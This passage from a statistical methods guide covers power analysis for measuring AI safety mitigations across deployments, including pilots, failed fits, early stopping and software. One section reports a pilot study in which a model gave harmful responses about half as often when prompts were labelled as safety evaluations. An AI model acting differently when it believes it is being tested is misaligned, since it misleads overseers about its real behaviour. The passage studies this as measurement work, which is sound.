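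The evaluator judges 500 runs per deployment per week in weeks 1 to 4 and 9 to 12, or 48,000 in all, and takes half of them from the high-risk tenth of prompts. For each deployment, the analysis computes a log ratio, the logarithm of the later failure rate divided by the earlier one. It subtracts the control deployment's log ratio from the log ratio of the mitigated deployment with the same model, then applies a t-test to the six differences. This is a randomised version of difference-in-differences on a log scale.

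This analysis is simple enough to approximate by hand, which provides a check on the code. As an illustration, let the weekly shifts ξₖₜ have a standard deviation of 0.3, let the effect vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.3, and let it vary between deployments of the same model with one of 0.2. The variance of each of the six differences is then

0.083 (runs) + 0.090 (weekly shifts) + 0.130 (differences in effect) = 0.303

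The expected difference is −0.69, the logarithm of a half, and the standard deviation is 0.55. A t-test on six such differences has about 70% power. The same calculation shows how much power each extra unit would add. These results come from the formula, and a simulation with the same assumptions should give similar results.

| Change to the plan | Deployments | Judged runs | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
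| None | 12 | 48,000 | 70% |
| Twice as many runs per week | 12 | 96,000 | 76% |
| Same runs spread over twice as many weeks | 12 | 48,000 | 76% |
| Twice as many deployments of the same six models | 24 | 48,000 | 79% |
| Twice as many models, with two deployments each | 24 | 48,000 | 94% |

Even unlimited runs would raise power only to 82%. Adding new models raises power most because it averages out every source of variation and gives a better estimate of how much the effect varies.

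The choice of analysis affects power as much as most of these additions do. A permutation test doesn't need the six differences to follow a normal curve, but with only six coin tosses it can detect the benefit only if all six differences favour the mitigation, which happens in about 52% of studies. Keeping the t-test but including all eight weeks after launch would add 24,000 runs and lower power to about 58%, because the effect has not yet appeared in part of that period.

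The simulation can then drop its simplifying assumptions. It can let traffic vary widely between customers, let weekly shifts persist into later weeks, and make the slowest deployments also the riskiest. Changing one assumption at a time shows which unit the study should sample more of.

| Quantity to vary | Extra unit to buy if power depends heavily on it |
|---|---|
| Baseline failure rate, or the high-risk share of judged runs | Runs |
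| Differences in effect between prompts, or the number of runs that share a template | Prompts |
| Differences in effect between models | Models |
| Differences in effect between deployments of one model | Deployments |
| Size of weekly shifts | Weeks if the shifts fade quickly, deployments if they persist |
| Latest possible onset | Weeks after launch |

Power in this plan depends heavily on how much models differ, which is hard to know. If the standard deviation between models is 0.1 instead of 0.3, power is about 82%, and if it is 0.5, power is about 52%. Adding new prompts would help little here, because nearly every run of live traffic already has its own prompt. It would help more if the evaluator replayed a fixed set of prompts in every deployment.

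### Using a pilot

A pilot can supply the failure rates and variances for step 3, but estimates from a small pilot are very uncertain. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (May 2026), Burnat and Davidson reported a pilot that tested whether models behave differently when a prompt is labeled as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 requests in two wordings each, placed each wording in three contexts, and sampled seven responses to every combination, which gave 840 trials per model but only 20 clusters.

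Comparing the two contexts has the same structure as testing a mitigation. For one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, harmful responses fell by about half, from 7.1% of trials presented as live use to 3.6% of those presented as an evaluation. From these results the paper forecasts that 439 trials would give 80% power. It then compares that number with a planned study of 480 requests, although each request supplies 14 matched pairs of trials. Reaching 80% power would take 32 requests if the pairs were independent and 439 if all 14 pairs from a request gave the same result.

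The paper's own regression, which allows for clustering, estimates an effect of −0.73 on the log-odds scale with a standard error of 0.54. Shrinking that error until the effect is 2.80 standard errors from zero would take about 85 requests. But a standard deviation estimated from 20 requests has a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate, even if the requests' effects are normally distributed. So the study could need anywhere from about 50 to 180 requests, even if the effect size were known exactly.

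Assuming a normal distribution is optimistic here. A single request produced 29 of the model's 48 harmful responses. Without it, the failure rate across all contexts would have been 2.4% instead of 5.7%, and a new sample of 20 requests might well include no similar request. Burnat and Davidson chose an analysis without random effects for this pilot partly because 20 requests give only imprecise estimates of the variances.

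The choice of judge adds further uncertainty about the sample size. A second judge flagged 16.1% of live-use responses and 13.6% of evaluation responses. The formula for independent runs gives about 620 runs per arm with the first judge's results and about 3,170 with the second's. An evaluator has to settle what counts as a failure before using a pilot to choose a sample size.

Planners can account for this uncertainty by drawing new variances from their plausible range in every repetition, so that the estimated power averages over them. They can also simulate a smaller effect than they expect. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) used a pilot to simulate 1,000 datasets for each sample size, then repeated the simulations with 75%, 50% and 25% of the pilot's effect. In one of its two scenarios, 524 observations gave 79%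 power at three quarters of the effect. At half the effect, 1,310 observations gave 87% power, and at a quarter, no tested sample size was adequate. The study planned for a significance threshold of 0.05 but reported its results at 0.01. A design with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 59% at 0.01.

Past studies can sometimes replace a pilot. Card and colleagues used regressions to predict how much new language models would improve on old ones and how often two models would agree on a question. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the regressions explained 97% of the variation in agreement but only 69% of the variation in improvement. Developers may also be able to estimate the variances from logs of earlier rollouts, but they should choose the effect size based on what reduction would be worth having.

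### When the model doesn't fit

If one arm has no failures, its estimated log-odds in a logistic regression head towards minus infinity and the standard error becomes very large. The usual test is then not significant, even when the mitigation has eliminated the failure. Suppose a small customer in the plan supplies 50 judged runs a week, drawn at random from its traffic. If its mitigated failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 37% chance of no failures in four weeks, in which case the logarithm in the planned analysis is undefined.

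Discarding simulated datasets where the model fit fails can give the wrong power. If 10% of fits fail and 80% of the others detect the effect, discarding the failed fits gives a power of 80%. Power is actually 72% if every failed fit counts as a missed detection, and at most 82% if a backup analysis detects the effect in all of those datasets. The evaluator should decide in advance what the real study would do when a fit fails, such as adding half a failure to each count or switching to an exact test, and include that rule in the simulated analysis. *Tidy simulation* (2025), a guide to writing simulation code, suggests recording any fitting problems that remain after testing as one of the outcomes.

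Few researchers report these problems. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, reviewed 482 simulation studies and found that only 23% mentioned failed or invalid results and only 14% said how they handled them. How a study handles such results can affect practice for decades. A popular rule that logistic regression needs ten events per variable comes from a 1996 simulation, and later work traced that study's findings to how it handled datasets that the regression could not fit.

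Fits that appear to succeed can also give misleading results. With few clusters, software often estimates a variance as zero, which it reports as a singular fit. If a mixed model estimates that the effect does not vary between AI models, its standard error is too small. The study of crossover trials with few clusters therefore counts singular fits separately from failed ones. Burnat and Davidson had a related problem when they resampled their 20 requests 1,000 times. For harmful responses, 26 fits failed. Others had so few harmful responses that their standard errors were unstable, and the p-value for one comparison rose from 0.025 to 0.18.

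### Looking at the results early

Evaluators often want to check the results of a rollout before it ends. If they test at the 5% level after each fifth of the data arrives and stop at the first significant result, a mitigation with no effect will appear to help or harm about 14% of the time.

Alpha spending controls this by dividing the 5% between the looks. The evaluator chooses a function that gives the total false-positive probability allowed by the time a share x of the information has arrived. One common choice is

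α(x) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√x)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It allows 0.01% by the first quarter, 0.6% by halfway, 2.4% by three quarters and 5% by the end. Early results must be very strong to stop the study, so the final test loses little power. With five equal looks, a similar rule raises the running example from 4,670 runs per arm to about 4,800. Using the same threshold at every look makes stopping early easier but raises the maximum to about 5,740.

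Information here means the precision of the estimate, which isn't proportional to the number of runs in a clustered study. In the six-model plan, a look after week 10 would include half of the post-onset runs but about 76% of the final information. A look at the benefit before week 9 would be misleading because the mitigation may not be working yet. Checks for harm, however, should start at launch. Standard thresholds also assume a normal statistic, which is a poor approximation for a t-test on six models. The evaluator should therefore include the looks in the simulation and check the false-positive rate of the whole procedure.

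Anytime-valid tests let researchers check the data after every result, without planning the checks in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the evidence in such a test as the money held by a bettor who bets against the hypothesis of no effect. If that hypothesis is true, the game is fair, so a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *CELEUS* (2026) applies this to language model evaluation and rejects the hypothesis once the bettor's money reaches 1/α, where α is the significance level.

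In a paired test with one run per prompt and version, each prompt whose outcome changes can be treated as a bet. A bettor who always stakes a third of the current winnings on the mitigation multiplies them by 4/3 when only the old version fails and by 2/3 when only the new one does. In the running example, about 68% of changes favour the mitigation, so the winnings reach 20 after roughly 50 changes on average, or about 3,500 prompts. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs about the same number for 80% power. The betting test is more flexible, but it can take much longer in an unlucky sequence, and the best stake depends on the unknown effect.

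Each bet must also be fair given all earlier results, and runs from one deployment aren't independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI models read price charts, handles this by betting on independent blocks of results. The six-model plan has only six such blocks. To reach 20, the bettor would have to stake about 65% each time and win all six bets, or stake everything each time and win the first five. A switchback suits this kind of test better because each new coin toss creates another bet.

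Monitoring several groups separately requires more observations. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compares one anytime-valid interval for the overall effect with separate intervals for each of J equal groups. In the simplest case, establishing the overall effect with separate intervals requires at least about J times as many observations. With 16 policy areas, that means at least about 16 times as many, so separate monitoring makes sense only if someone will act on the results for single areas.

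An evaluator who wants to measure a failure rate, rather than test for a reduction, can stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops a Bayesian method for doing this with language models. The method requires that the model not change during the test and that prompts run in random order, not with all the easy ones first. For hypothesis tests, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites work showing that Bayes factors, a Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by early stopping only under specific conditions.

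### Software

*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, a free Python library for comparing language systems. The library simulates evaluations, estimates minimum detectable effects and assesses whether reported gains are reliable. It suits comparing two versions on a test set. The abstract doesn't mention deployments, calendar time or delayed onset, so an evaluator should confirm that sk-power supports these before using it to plan a rollout.

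According to the manual for version 4.2, by Hughes, Hakhu and colleagues (2026), the R package swCRTdesign calculates power for yes-or-no outcomes on the log-odds scale, with either an immediate effect or one that varies with exposure time. It accepts different numbers of runs in each deployment and period, periods without data, and correlations that fade over time. One example in the manual has a baseline rate of only 0.014% and 17,719 to 456,132 observations per cluster.

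The package can also represent a gradual onset by giving the share of the effect present in each period after launch. For onsets spread evenly over four weeks, the weekly shares are about 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 and then 1. It applies the same shares to every deployment, so it captures the average delay but not the extra variation from deployments that start at different times.

The package's formula-based functions also use normal thresholds, which overstate power when there are few clusters. In the six-model plan, a normal threshold would make 70% power look like 87%. The package's simulation function, swSimPwr, can return error codes for fits that don't converge, and the manual recommends running a simulation with the effect set to zero when samples are small. The default of 500 repetitions gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points at 80% power.

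The package has random effects for deployments, for their changes over time, for their response to the mitigation and for individuals measured repeatedly, but not for models that serve several deployments or prompts that recur across them. Hughes, Lee and colleagues had the same problem in their blood-pressure trial, where each treatment team served several clinics. They left the variation between teams out of the power calculation because the software could not include it.

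In the original six-model plan, an evaluator can work around this by combining the differences between models and between deployments into one term with a standard deviation of 0.36, because only one deployment of each model receives the mitigation. With two mitigated deployments per model, using a single term would treat twelve related effects as independent and overstate the power, so the evaluator would have to write the simulation from the full equation.
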